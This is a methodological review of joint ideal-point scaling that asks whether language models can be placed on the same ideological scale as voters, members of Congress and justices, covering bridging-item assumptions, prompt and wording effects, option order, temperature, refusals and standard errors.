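If respondents rate enough well-known leaders, the method can place people from different party systems on one scale. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* does this for 11,245 respondents from eighteen Latin American countries, using their ratings of leaders such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama. This assumes that a Chilean and a Venezuelan see Chávez as holding the same position. *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential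 Item Functioning* drops that assumption by adding anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions that all respondents rate. It concludes that most variation in Americans' ideology ratings does not come from differences in how they use the scale. If so, a correction that treats all the variation as distortion removes some real disagreement about where politicians stand.

A chatbot's self-placement, the number it gives for its own position, may have little to do with how it answers policy questions, so researchers who want a position based on those answers have to rely on bridging items.

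### Do citizens and legislators answer the same items?

Lewis and Tausanovitch define a bridging item as common to two groups only if its cutpoint and discrimination are the same for both, which identical wording does not guarantee. They were the first to test whether bridging items meet this condition for citizens and legislators.

The test needs more than one item. Suppose a researcher scales senators and respondents separately, and one shared item has cutpoint 0 and discrimination 2 on the respondents' scale but cutpoint 0.5 and discrimination 1 on the senators'. The rule

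respondents' scale = −0.25 + 0.5 × senators' scale

makes the two versions agree perfectly. A suitable shift and stretch exist for any single item, since there are two numbers to match and two to choose. A second item can contradict the first. If its cutpoint is 1.5 on the senators' scale, the rule puts it at 0.5 for respondents, and an actual cutpoint of 1.2 would mean that at least one of the two items does not work the same way in both groups.

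Lewis and Tausanovitch ran this comparison on two datasets, Bafumi and Herron's and one from Stephen Jessee's *Spatial Voting in the 2004 Presidential Election* (2009). Jessee's survey respondents each answered an average of 11 questions, randomly selected from 27 about actual Senate votes. A typical question described an amendment requiring gun makers and sellers to include child safety locks. For each dataset, Lewis and Tausanovitch fitted a joint model, in which linking items have the same parameters for citizens and legislators, and a separate model, in which they don't.

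| | Jessee's data | Bafumi and Herron's data |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators' votes on linking items classified correctly, joint model | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| The same votes, separate model | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Citizens' answers to linking items classified correctly, joint model | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| The same answers, separate model | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Bayes factor in favour of the separate model | e⁶³⁹ | e¹²⁵⁷ |

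A Bayes factor compares how well two models account for the data, and the Bayes factors here are overwhelming. With thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference between groups can produce a large Bayes factor, but a loss of six or seven percentage points in accuracy on legislators' votes is not trivial. Legislators' votes on linking items are a small part of Jessee's data, so this loss is easy to overlook in the overall figures. Across all votes and answers, the joint model classifies 83.1 per cent correctly and the separate model 83.3 per cent.

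Lewis and Tausanovitch also tested how far they could move the legislators before the fit worsened as much as it had under the bridging assumption. In Jessee's data, they could shift all the senators by half a standard deviation or almost double their spread. In Bafumi and Herron's, they could shift the legislators by a quarter of a standard deviation, or double or halve their spread. A researcher who accepts the misfit caused by the bridging assumption has little reason to reject these other arrangements, although the figures aren't a formal margin of error. Some of the arrangements would change the conclusion about who is close to whom.

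The loss of fit fell almost entirely on legislators because citizens gave far more of the answers. In Bafumi and Herron's data, 8,219 respondents answered about eight linking questions each, roughly 66,000 answers, while 629 officials could have given at most about 10,700. The program therefore estimated cutpoints and discriminations that suited the citizens.

Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, identified this as a general problem with the standard method, because the larger group can determine what the common scale measures. He proposes estimating the item parameters from one group alone and using them to place the other. Doing this once with the citizens' parameters and once with the legislators' shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of group. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll‐Call “Votes”*,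 note that Jessee agrees with Lewis and Tausanovitch that different structures generate legislators' votes and citizens' answers, but disagrees with them about whether joint scaling remains useful.

Adding forty language models to a survey of 60,000 people would hardly change the estimated item parameters, but adding them to a dataset of nine justices would largely determine the estimates. Estimating the parameters from the justices alone prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that the cases relate to political position in the same way for language models as for justices.

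### Citizens who follow the legislators' pattern only loosely

A less drastic approach than separating the groups is to keep the legislators' item parameters and let each citizen depart from them by his or her own amount. The probability of a yes becomes

P(yes) = logistic(a(θ − b)/σ)

with σ fixed at 1 for legislators and estimated for citizens. At θ = 1, on an item with a = 2 and b = 0, a citizen with σ = 1 answers yes with probability 0.88 and a citizen with σ = 2 with probability 0.73. As σ grows, the citizen's answers depend less and less on the dimension that organizes the votes of legislators.

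Political scientists who fitted such a model to American surveys found that partisans who follow politics mostly had a smaller σ than inattentive independents, although the pattern varied across surveys. Researchers who ignore these differences treat all citizens as if they organized their opinions like senators. The model lets citizens be noisier than legislators, but it still assumes that each item divides both groups at the same point.

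### What a survey "vote" measures

Hill and Huber doubt that asking people how they would vote on a bill makes their answers comparable with legislators' votes. Members of Congress know current law and have staff to explain a bill. Earlier research had shown that people in surveys will give opinions even on bills that do not exist.

Hill and Huber tested whether information matters in three survey experiments with more than 9,000 respondents. Everyone saw bills or court cases of the kind that earlier studies had used, and some respondents also received facts that a legislator would have known. Depending on the experiment, these facts were how each party had voted, the overall vote margin without a party breakdown, or the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the bill's effect on the budget. Each of these kinds of information changed people's answers.

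Respondents who saw the party split became less centrist and closer to the legislators of the party they preferred. This narrowed the gap between members of Congress and their supporters, so Hill and Huber suggest that part of Bafumi and Herron's finding about extreme legislators may be an artefact of how surveys measure opinion. Party information also changed answers about Supreme Court decisions.

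Hill and Huber have two pieces of evidence that people shown a party split don't simply obey their party. If they did, their first answers would be the better measure of their views. The party split had less effect on people who felt confident about judging policy in that area, which suggests that respondents use it when they know little. The budget estimate and the overall margin also changed answers, though neither indicated what a respondent's party wanted. The experiments can't establish which of a person's two answers is the true preference, but they do show that the same person can have two positions on the same bill, depending on what the question includes.

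Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Random errors cancel out over many questions, but missing information that makes people look centrist on one bill tends to make them look centrist on the next.

### What a bridging item has to share

Statistically, each shared question must have the same cutpoint and discrimination for legislators, voters and language models. Whether it does depends on how each group interprets the options and why it chooses one over another.

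Both groups need to compare the same proposal with the same alternative. In the minimum-wage example, a rise from $10 to $14 has a cutpoint of $12. If a survey question mentions only the $14, the cutpoint is about $10.60 for a respondent who believes the current minimum is $7.25. The gap between the two policies is also wider, which raises the discrimination from 2 per dollar to about 3.4. A chatbot could make the same mistake if most of its training text predates the current law. Stating the existing law in the question fixes this problem.

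Legislators and voters sometimes vote on the same proposal. Twenty-three American states let citizens challenge a law that the legislature has passed, and Matsusaka (2025) compares legislators' votes on such laws with their constituents' votes in the referendum. He compares the votes law by law, without estimating ideal points, so a legislator can agree with constituents on one issue and disagree on another. A researcher could put the same laws to a chatbot and count how often its answers match each group's votes. This would avoid the assumptions behind a common scale, but it would not measure how far apart the chatbot and each group are.

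Even when the proposals are identical, the groups may have different reasons for their choices. Party whips press legislators to vote with their party, and party leaders decide which bills come to a vote and when. Survey respondents and chatbots face neither constraint. Lewis and Tausanovitch add that a bill's apparent subject can mislead an outsider, since a bill that looks like environmental policy may really be about which districts receive energy spending. When both parties whip a vote, they push Democrats and Republicans further apart, so the bill separates legislators more sharply than their opinions alone would. Pressure on only one party, as on the vote to raise the borrowing limit, moves the cutpoint, the position on the scale where a legislator is equally likely to vote yes or no.

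An item should also measure the same dimension in both groups. If it measures economic views in one group and religious views in the other, its discrimination in the second group may be near zero or have the opposite sign. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) provides an example with left-right self-placement. In the United States, placing oneself on the right has a correlation of 0.51 with socially conservative views. The correlation is −0.20 in Slovakia and −0.18 in Czechia, probably because people there still associate "left" with the former communist regime. A researcher who used self-placement to join Americans and Slovaks would partly reverse the scale for one of the groups.

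In the same data, social and economic positions correlate unusually strongly in the United States, at 0.70, while the median correlation within countries is −0.015. A questionnaire that mixes the two subjects can therefore place Americans on a single line, but not most other publics. Before using such a questionnaire on a chatbot, a researcher has to check whether the chatbot's social and economic answers are correlated as Americans' are.

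Finally, there must be enough items with cutpoints near the actors the researcher wants to place. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about an actor is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is that actor's probability of a yes. With a = 2, an item whose cutpoint is at the actor's position has an information of 1, and one whose cutpoint is two units away has about 0.07, so it takes 14 distant items to replace one close item. The standard error of a position is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Ten close items give a standard error of 0.32 and ten distant ones give 1.19, which is too large to tell most senators apart.

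### A shift that looks exactly like a position

Suppose that every bridging item has a cutpoint b for legislators, but that for chatbots each cutpoint lies further to the right by the same amount δ. A chatbot then needs to be δ further to the right than a legislator to have the same chance of giving the conservative answer. Its true position is θ. The exponent in the two-parameter formula becomes

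a(θ − (b + δ)) = a((θ − δ) − b)

The left side describes a chatbot at θ that answers shifted items, and the right side describes one at θ − δ that answers the same items as the legislators. Both give the same probability for every answer to every item, so the likelihood of the whole table is also the same.

If the chatbot's position is θ but its cutpoints are all δ higher than everyone else's, a researcher who assumes equal cutpoints will place it at θ − δ, and no fit statistic can reveal the mistake. The percentage of answers classified correctly, the likelihood, and the accuracy on held-out answers depend only on the answers and their probabilities, which are the same under both descriptions. Adding items makes the wrong position look more certain, because its standard error shrinks. In a Bayesian model, a strong prior may favor one description over the other, but only because of the prior.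 Graded response and unfolding models have the same problem, since they too use only distances between actors and points on the scale.

The Bayes factors of Lewis and Tausanovitch can't detect such a shift either. Their separate model does better when different linking items imply different ways to line up the two scales. If all the items were shifted equally, they would imply the same alignment, and the joint model would fit just as well as the separate one.

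A tendency to say yes can produce a uniform shift. If yes is the liberal answer to every question and all the questions have the same discrimination, a chatbot that favours yes regardless of content looks further left by the same amount on each question. If yes is the liberal answer to half the questions and the conservative answer to the other half, the tendency's effects on the estimate largely cancel out, but it leaves a visible pattern of misfit. Balancing the direction of the questions therefore protects against yes-saying, but not against a prompt that makes a chatbot's answers more liberal whether the liberal answer is yes or no.

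A stretch can be invisible as well. If one group's discriminations are half as large and its cutpoints are twice as far from zero, then

(a/2)(θ − 2b) = a(θ/2 − b)

and the group looks half as spread out as it really is. Citizens or chatbots that seem moderate beside legislators could, in principle, owe some of that moderation to such a stretch.

**When only some items shift.** The estimate then moves by roughly the share of the information that comes from the shifted items. To see why, hold the item parameters at the legislators' values. The maximum-likelihood position is the one at which the weighted count of expected yeses equals the weighted count of actual yeses, with each item weighted by its discrimination. Near the true position, a small change in θ changes item j's contribution to the expected count by its information Iⱼ times that change. A shift of δⱼ in the item's cutpoint changes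 its contribution to the actual count by −Iⱼδⱼ on average. Setting the two totals equal gives

estimated position ≈ θ − (sum of Iⱼδⱼ)/(sum of Iⱼ)

With three items at −1, 0 and +1, all with a = 2, the middle item provides 54 per cent of the information about an actor at zero, and each of the others provides 23 per cent. If the middle item shifts by 0.5 and the others stay fixed, the estimate moves by 0.27 according to the formula and by 0.25 according to the exact calculation. Weighting the items equally would predict a third of the shift, about 0.17.

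A shift in only some of the items is visible in the answers, because those items disagree with the rest. But if half of the items put a chatbot near the median Democrat and the other half put it half a unit further left, the researcher can't tell from the answers alone which half to trust.

**When discriminations are weaker.** If chatbots have the same cutpoints as legislators but respond less sharply to them, the usual result is that they look too moderate. With a single cutpoint b shared by all items, and discriminations that are a fraction c of the legislators', the estimate settles at

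b + c(θ − b)

so halving the discriminations halves the distance from the cutpoint. With many items at each of the cutpoints −1, 0 and +1, legislators' discriminations of 2 and chatbots' discriminations of 1, a chatbot at 1 ends up at about 0.69 and one at 2 at about 1.30. Both move towards the middle of the cutpoints.

The pull doesn't always occur. If the only cutpoints are at −3 and +3, the program places a chatbot whose true position is 0.5 at about 1.5, which is too far out. Weak discrimination makes the chatbot give the conservative answer to the right-hand item 8 per cent of the time. The program's model predicts less than 1 per cent for someone at 0.5, so the program places the chatbot further to the right. Unlike the exact shift, a loss of discrimination at unchanged cutpoints generally produces a detectable misfit if the cutpoints differ and there are enough answers.

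### A large scale with few links

Ibrahim and colleagues' scaling of 141 countries has far more data than any comparison of citizens and legislators, but it also has a severe bridging problem. They combined nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, with 1.14 million respondents, and estimated positions on four dimensions. The programmes used different questionnaires, and the only links between them are the 134 items, out of 1,299, that appear in two or more programmes. The national election studies contribute 777 items, but just 29 connect them to the international programmes, and only five of those measure the economic dimension.

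Most shared items differ in wording, so Ibrahim and colleagues decided by hand which questions measure the same thing and which direction each one runs. For instance, "immigrants take jobs away" and "immigrants are good for the economy" measure the same attitude in opposite directions. Coding an item backwards produces no error message, and correcting the direction of 277 items changed the estimates more than any choice about the statistical model.

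They could observe something close to the shift that most researchers cannot detect, because many countries took part in more than one survey programme. Estimates for the same population at about the same time differed by up to 0.7 standard deviations between programmes, when they should have been about equal. One round of the European Social Survey placed people on average 0.61 higher than one wave of the World Values Survey did, and it placed them higher in all eight countries that the two shared.

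The size of these gaps depends on the questions. When a programme repeats its questionnaire, consecutive waves differ by only 0.05 to 0.11. The International Social Survey Programme changes its topic between waves, and its 2018 and 2023 waves differ by 0.53. Real changes in opinion might explain some of that difference, but not the gaps between programmes that appear in country after country. A chatbot's position could differ by more than half a standard deviation depending on which programme's questions it answered.

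Ibrahim and colleagues also compared the items' discriminations across five world regions. The median correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, so those items separate people in much the same way across regions. It was 0.57 for economic attitudes and only 0.28 for social liberalism. The researchers therefore use the social liberalism scores to rank countries, not to measure the distances between them.

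The survey programmes share too few items to allow a formal test of whether those items work the same way in every programme. Of the 219 items on social liberalism, 198 appear in only one programme, and the other 21 would have to both link the programmes and serve as the standard for checking that link. On the economic dimension, two ways of calculating a country's average position correlate at only 0.70, compared with 0.96 or more on the other three dimensions. A chatbot that answered the economic questions of a national election study would be linked to the international surveys by at most five items.

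## Collecting answers from a language model

Researchers can take a senator's answers from a public record, but they have to generate a chatbot's answers using their own prompts and settings. Two researchers who give the same chatbot the same items can therefore get different answers, and readers have to judge the prompts and settings from each researcher's description of them.

### The role

Aldahoul and colleagues tested how much telling a model to pretend to be a voter affects its answers. They used 92 questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study and five variations of their prompt. Three kept the voter role but used a different verb ("imagine", "state" or "indicate"), one dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer as a language model. They compared the answers to each variation with the original answers using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that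 is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted refusals as a third answer beside Support and Oppose, so κ was lower if a model refused questions it had originally answered.

| Change to the prompt | Average κ, the 33 models that took a side on at least half the items in every version | Average κ, all models with a reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Another verb, still a voter | 0.765 | 0.669 |
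| No role | 0.717 | 0.615 |
| Answer as a language model | 0.621 | 0.526 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude from the 33 models that the verb makes essentially no difference to the positions. This is a generous reading, because κ ignores the direction in which answers change. For a model that answers Support about half the time, a κ of 0.765 means that 11 of the 92 answers changed. If the model gave 20 conservative answers before and all 11 changes went in one direction, it now gives 9 or 31. If the changes nearly cancelled out, it gives 19 or 21. The κ can be the same in both cases, so a reader also needs the estimated position under each prompt.

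A low κ can also have different causes. When the role is dropped, κ is 0.571 for GPT 5.4 and 0.490 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. GPT 5.4 still took a side on 98 per cent of the items, but its κ on those was only 0.519, so it switched sides on many of them. GPT-OSS 120B took a side on only 76 per cent, but its κ on those was 0.870, so its low overall κ came mostly from items where it stopped taking a side.

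More detailed roles can shift a model's answers much further. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, using short descriptions of their work, background and interests. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The answers covered 14 to 35 per cent of the test's space for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 49 per cent for models with more than 70 billion.

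Adding an explicit right-authoritarian label then moved every model in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on the economic axis, while the largest models moved as intended. The invented people don't represent any real population, so the 49 per cent shows how far a role can move a model but is weak evidence of how far the model moves for ordinary users.

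Where the researcher puts the political cue in the prompt also matters. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 200 yes/no questions on economic and personal freedom. They first used the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to assign each model the role of a political consultant with a left or right position. Most models, including GPT-4.1, gave much the same answers in either role, but the answers of Gemma 2 2B and two small GPT-5 models shifted markedly. A list of left or right stances on nine topics worked little better.

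The results changed when Bianchi and colleagues put the cue in the user's message, as four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers. The models' answers then shifted significantly, especially on economic questions and in larger, newer models. Researchers often include sample questions just to get one-word replies, but political samples can steer the answers that follow. For the system-prompt experiments, Bianchi and colleagues used samples on neutral subjects, such as whether to take off one's shoes indoors, with randomly chosen answers.

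Information about the user has a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) placed short biographies of the user before survey questions, using 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The eight models they analyzed gave self-described liberals and conservatives answers that differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. A researcher who collects answers through a personal account that stores facts about its owner may therefore be measuring the owner's politics too.

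### Wording

The same experiments tested the effect of wording across ten models and ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one treatment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote each question twice, once in the vocabulary of each side of the debate, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they built an assumption into the question, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

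Changing the vocabulary moved answers by 0.74 points on average and changing the assumptions moved them by 1.14, both towards the side that the wording suggested. The change in vocabulary moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Among the closed models, with multiple-choice answers, this rate was 20.9 per cent for GPT-6 Luna but at most 0.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

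The multiple-choice result for assumptions is harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers "agree" (4 out of 5) both to a statement that immigration strains public services and to a statement that it helps growth. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reverse the score for the anti-immigration statement, so the answers become 2 and 4. The treatment then appears to have moved the model by two points, even though a person could consistently hold both views. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison measures agreement with politically slanted statements and not purely a change in policy stance.

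In a joint scaling, a consistent slant in vocabulary is worse than an occasional one. If a researcher summarises every bill in one party's vocabulary, the chatbot's cutpoints may all shift in the same direction, which can't be distinguished from a different position. For survey questions, researchers can avoid this by reusing the wording that the human respondents saw. Legislators didn't vote on a two-line summary, so for bills the researcher should write at least two summaries with different slants and compare the resulting positions.

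Another useful check is to reverse the questions. In Bianchi and colleagues' original questions, a yes always favoured more freedom. When they rewrote the questions so that yes meant less freedom, most models shifted in unexpected directions in response to the left and right samples. They suspect that the models had been trained on similar questions, though a tendency to answer yes could also contribute. Their final experiment used both versions of every question and also varied the language of the questionnaire, which a later section covers.

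### One word or free text

A researcher who wants a complete matrix of answers usually tells the model to reply with one of the listed options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues criticised this practice in studies that used the Political Compass Test. They found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose an option. The answers also varied with how the prompt forced the choice, and changed again when models could reply in free text. The models they tested are now old, but later experiments have found the same problem.

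Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts and collected both multiple-choice and free-text answers. Among the seven open-weight models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of matched cases. Neither format was consistently more robust to wording. Changes in vocabulary affected multiple-choice answers more than free text in nine of the ten models, while changes in assumptions affected free text more in eight.

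Free text is closer to what users see, but each reply has to be converted into a score. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three language models as judges. Pairs of judges chose the same category (for, neutral or against) for 70 to 78 per cent of replies from open-weight models, but the judges agreed with one another on only 40 to 58 per cent of replies from closed models. In a sample of 200 replies from the open-weight models, the judges' median score was on the same side as the human consensus in 80.5 per cent of cases.

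Random coding errors weaken the link between a model's position and its recorded answers. If a model would give the liberal reply 95 per cent of the time and a judge reverses one reply in ten, the matrix will show 86 per cent. Such errors usually make a model look more moderate than it is. A study based on free text should therefore report how often its judges agree for each model separately, because an average across models can hide one whose replies the judges can't classify.

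### The order of the options

A model may choose an option because of its place in the list. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded one base model, Mistral Nemo, for this reason. It answered Support to every question with the options in one order and Oppose to every question with them in the other.

If a model answers Support to every item, its estimated position depends entirely on how the researcher wrote the questions, and it may look unremarkable. Suppose ten items have cutpoints at 0 and discriminations of 2 or −2, and Support is the liberal answer to six and the conservative answer to four. The model gets a position of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.32, which makes it look like a moderate just left of centre. If Support is the liberal answer to nine of the ten, the same answers give it a position of −1.10.

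Repeating a prompt with the answer options in the same order can't reveal whether a model favors options because of their position. Aldahoul and colleagues used Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among more than two sets of answers, to test consistency across repeated runs and across shuffled options. On bills from the 118th Congress, DeepSeek 2 Lite scored 0.98 when the order stayed the same and 0.23 when it changed. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, fell from 0.63 to −0.10, yet it is one of the most liberal models on their map of Congress.

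Aldahoul and colleagues describe the outputs as largely consistent under shuffling, except for Llama 3.2 1B. This is true of most models, but DeepSeek 2 Lite was also inconsistent on bills, where GPT 3.5 Turbo reached only 0.52. The check used an older set of 31 models that doesn't include GPT 5.4 or Grok 4. Researchers can detect the problem in new data by asking each question in both orders and comparing the answers. If a model always picks the first option, averaging the two orders cancels that preference but reveals nothing about the model's politics, so researchers should drop the model instead of placing it at the centre.

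### Temperature and repetition

Temperature is the setting that makes the program always pick the most probable token (at 0) or draw tokens according to their probabilities (at 1). For a choice between two one-token answers, if p is the probability of a yes at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

p(T) = logistic(log(p/(1 − p))/T)

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of giving the liberal answer to each of 46 survey questions. At temperature 0 it gives 46 liberal answers, at temperature 1 about 28, and at temperature 2 about 25. Depending on the temperature, a scaling program would place the same model at the far left, slightly left of centre, or even closer to the centre. Temperature 0 makes a study easier to repeat, but the answers then show only which way the model leans on each question, not how strongly.

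Bianchi and colleagues compared each model's most probable answer with its probability of a yes. In their first experiment, Gemma 2 2B and the small GPT-5 models shifted markedly when the researchers counted the most probable answers, but much less when they averaged the probabilities. This would happen if many of the probabilities were close to 0.5, since a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the answer from yes to no but barely affects the average.

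If a provider hides the probabilities of a model's answers, a researcher can estimate them by repeating the question and counting how often each answer appears. Bianchi and colleagues ran each question ten times at the maximum temperature. With ten runs, an answer's share has a standard error of up to 0.16, and a high temperature pulls that share towards one half. If the maximum is 2, for example, a probability of 0.90 would become 0.75. Running the question at temperature 1 avoids this distortion.

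Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Aldahoul and colleagues report a median agreement above 0.95 across repeated runs, but agreement was only 0.73 for Grok on the 2024 survey and 0.71 for DeepSeek 3 on bills. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used each model's default temperature and ran each wording prompt five times. Most models rarely contradicted themselves in multiple choice, though Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 17.0 per cent of cases in the assumptions treatment. When runs disagree, recording the share of each answer preserves more information than recording the majority answer alone.

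### The exact model version

A product name can refer to several models with different politics. Aldahoul and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral Small, 2409 and 2603, and scored each by issue on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. On policing, the older version scored 0.81 and the newer one −0.21. On abortion, the older version scored −0.34 and the newer one 0.60. Each score is based on only a few questions, but an entry labelled only "Mistral Small" would have been wrong about one of the versions.

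A provider can change or withdraw a model that runs on its servers, so a version number is not always enough to identify which model gave the answers. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore list the exact identifiers and the dates of collection. A researcher can download and keep an open-weight model, but also has to record how it was compressed. Bianchi and colleagues ran their local models in a version that stores each weight in about four bits. This saves memory, but their Llama 3.1 8B may give different answers from an uncompressed one.

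Adding a new version's answers to an old version's row would treat two different models as one. If data collection takes months, the researcher can repeat a few early items at the end to check whether the model has changed.

### Refusals

The left-hand column of the κ table covers only the 33 models that took a side on enough items in every version of the prompt, which excludes all five Gemini models. Its higher averages therefore apply to models that keep answering when the prompt changes. Similarly, a map that leaves out models with many refusals shows the politics of models that answer more often, and a company can remove its product from the map by training it to decline to answer.

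Comparing only answered items can make a model look stable when it is answering selectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side on 87 per cent of items under the reworded voter prompts but on only 2 per cent without a role. Its κ on that 2 per cent is 1.000, but this is based on only two questions. Readers need the number of answers behind each agreement score to interpret it.

Researchers can leave the cells for refusals blank, score refusals as a middle category between support and opposition, or model refusal as a separate outcome. The table compares the first two methods using 20 items with cutpoints at 0 and discriminations of size 2. A refusal scored in the middle category counts as half a conservative answer.

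| What the model does | Position if it answered everything | Refusals left blank | Refusals in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 18 liberal and 2 conservative answers, but refuses half of each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.42 |
| Would give 12 liberal and 8 conservative answers, but refuses 6 of the conservative ones | −0.20 | −0.90 | −0.55 |

Leaving refusals blank does not bias the model's estimated position if they are unrelated to the answers it would have given. If the model refuses mainly when its answer would be conservative, blank cells make it look more liberal than it is. The researcher can't tell from the matrix which case applies, because the answers needed to check are missing. Coding refusals as a middle category makes a model that refuses often look like a centrist, even if every answer it gives is partisan.

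Modelling refusals separately prevents them from being mistaken for centrist answers. The simplest way to do this is to report the language model's position together with its refusal rate for each topic. A later section describes a two-stage model that estimates both. Recovering the answers that the language model withheld still requires further assumptions. A prompt that gets it to answer the same items offers a clue to those answers, but also changes the role or the wording.

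Refusals can also depend on the experimental condition. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 per cent of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' biography prompts, and it more often failed to respond when the biography described a conservative. Its average answers to liberals and conservatives therefore covered different sets of questions. The researchers excluded the model from that analysis and checked that the remaining models' results held on questions answered under every ideology.

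Retrying after a refusal hides how often a model refuses. A model that declines 80 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of answering at least once in five attempts. The matrix then contains an ordinary answer where a user would usually have received none, so a study that retries should report the refusal rate on the first attempt.

### What the standard error should cover

A scaling program treats each row of data as one respondent's answers, and its standard error reflects the limited number of items. In Aldahoul and colleagues' analysis of the Supreme Court, each language model contributes one row, so the intervals around a model's position can't include the variation between runs or prompts.

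Which variation to include depends on the claim. For a claim about one exact prompt, repeated runs are enough. A claim about how a model answers "as a voter" covers many reasonable prompts, so its standard error has to include both sources. Suppose a researcher writes P prompts, runs each one R times on the same items and averages the estimated positions. If positions vary with a standard deviation of s between prompts and r between runs of the same prompt, the standard error of the average is

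√(s²/P + r²/(P × R))

With standard deviations of s = 0.3 between prompts and r = 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, fifty runs of one prompt have a standard error of 0.014 if the researcher counts only the variation between runs. For a claim about the model's position across prompts, the standard error is 0.30. Splitting the fifty runs evenly across five prompts reduces this second figure to about 0.13. At temperature 0, runs of the same prompt may be identical, and a standard error based on them alone would be zero.

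It is a mistake to enter the fifty runs as answers to fifty times as many items, because the program would treat them as independent evidence and report a standard error about seven times too small. Items on the same topic are not fully independent either. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared opposing wordings 40 times, once for each combination of model, format and treatment. All 40 comparisons were statistically significant when they treated each topic in each country as a separate observation, and 38 remained so when they allowed for correlation between answers on the same topic.

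The formula also treats the items as fixed. If the claim extends to similar questions that the researcher didn't ask, the choice of items adds error that more prompts or runs can't remove. One way to include all three sources of error is to resample the collected prompts, runs and items at random, re-estimate the position, and repeat this many times. The spread of the estimates is the standard error, although it will be rough with only five prompts.

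Changes of role don't belong in this calculation, because averaging a model's positions as a voter and as a justice would hide the difference between them. Deliberately slanted wording doesn't belong either, because its effect has a known direction. The researcher should instead report a position for each slant.

A researcher comparing two chatbots should give both the same prompts and calculate the difference between their positions on each prompt. If a new wording moves both chatbots 0.3 to the left, each position is uncertain, but the distance between them hasn't changed.

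## Placing models among members of Congress and Supreme Court justices

Researchers can ask a chatbot and a voter the same survey question word for word, but a chatbot doesn't encounter bills as members of Congress do or cases as justices do. Aldahoul and colleagues nevertheless scaled models together with each group. People far outnumber models in the Congress exercise, while models outnumber people in the Court exercise.

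### The map of Congress

For Congress, Aldahoul and colleagues collected 1,221 floor votes on legislation, cast by 1,327 members of the House and Senate from the 110th Congress, which opened in January 2007, to the 119th. They left out committee and procedural votes because it's much harder to give a model enough context to vote on those consistently.

They then put the same votes to 42 models. The prompt began "Pretend that you are a member of the United States House of Representatives", followed by a statement that the Speaker had put a bill or resolution to a vote, an instruction to answer only Yay, Nay or Abstain, and a description of the vote. The data include Senate votes, but the only role in the published prompt is House member.

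The researchers fitted a two-dimensional map with W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE that gives each member one fixed position, so a senator who moved to the right between 2007 and 2025 appears at a single point between their earlier and later positions. On the first dimension, Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap. The models are to the left of most Republicans and spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 are the most conservative, and Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Calme 3.3 3B are the most liberal. Llama 3.2 1B's position means little because its votes on bills changed with the order of the options.

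Aldahoul and colleagues also compared votes without a spatial model, using the 118th Congress (2023–2024). For each bill, they calculated the share of Democrats who voted the same way as a given language model, then averaged these shares over all bills. They did the same for Republicans. Every model agreed more with one party than the other, but for most the gap was small compared with that for members of Congress. The researchers take this as further evidence that most models are moderate. This evidence is weak because a model that voted at random would also agree equally with both parties, at about 50 per cent.

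Llama 3.2 is among the most Republican-leaning models in this comparison, although its 1B version is among the most liberal on the map. The two analyses cover different bills, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would describe the model wrongly.

### Which way the second dimension points

Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the map's vertical axis as civil rights and social justice, and conclude that models are much more liberal on it than most Democrats in Congress. But their description of the map is inconsistent. They call the positive end of the axis conservative and write that Republicans are more numerous there. They then place most models both "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the median Democrat. If the positive end is conservative, a model above the Republicans is more conservative than both parties. Elsewhere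 they write that the models "bracket the Democratic distribution", which would put some models on each side of it.

The figure's caption and the later discussion both describe the models as liberal on this dimension, but neither explains which way the axis runs. The supplement reports no second-dimension coordinates that could resolve the conflict. In all the passages, most models lie away from most Republicans on this axis, but the text doesn't establish in which direction. The sign of a coordinate wouldn't show the direction either, because the votes fit equally well with the axis flipped. A reader would need the positions of members with well-known records on civil rights and a list of the bills on which votes split most sharply along the axis.

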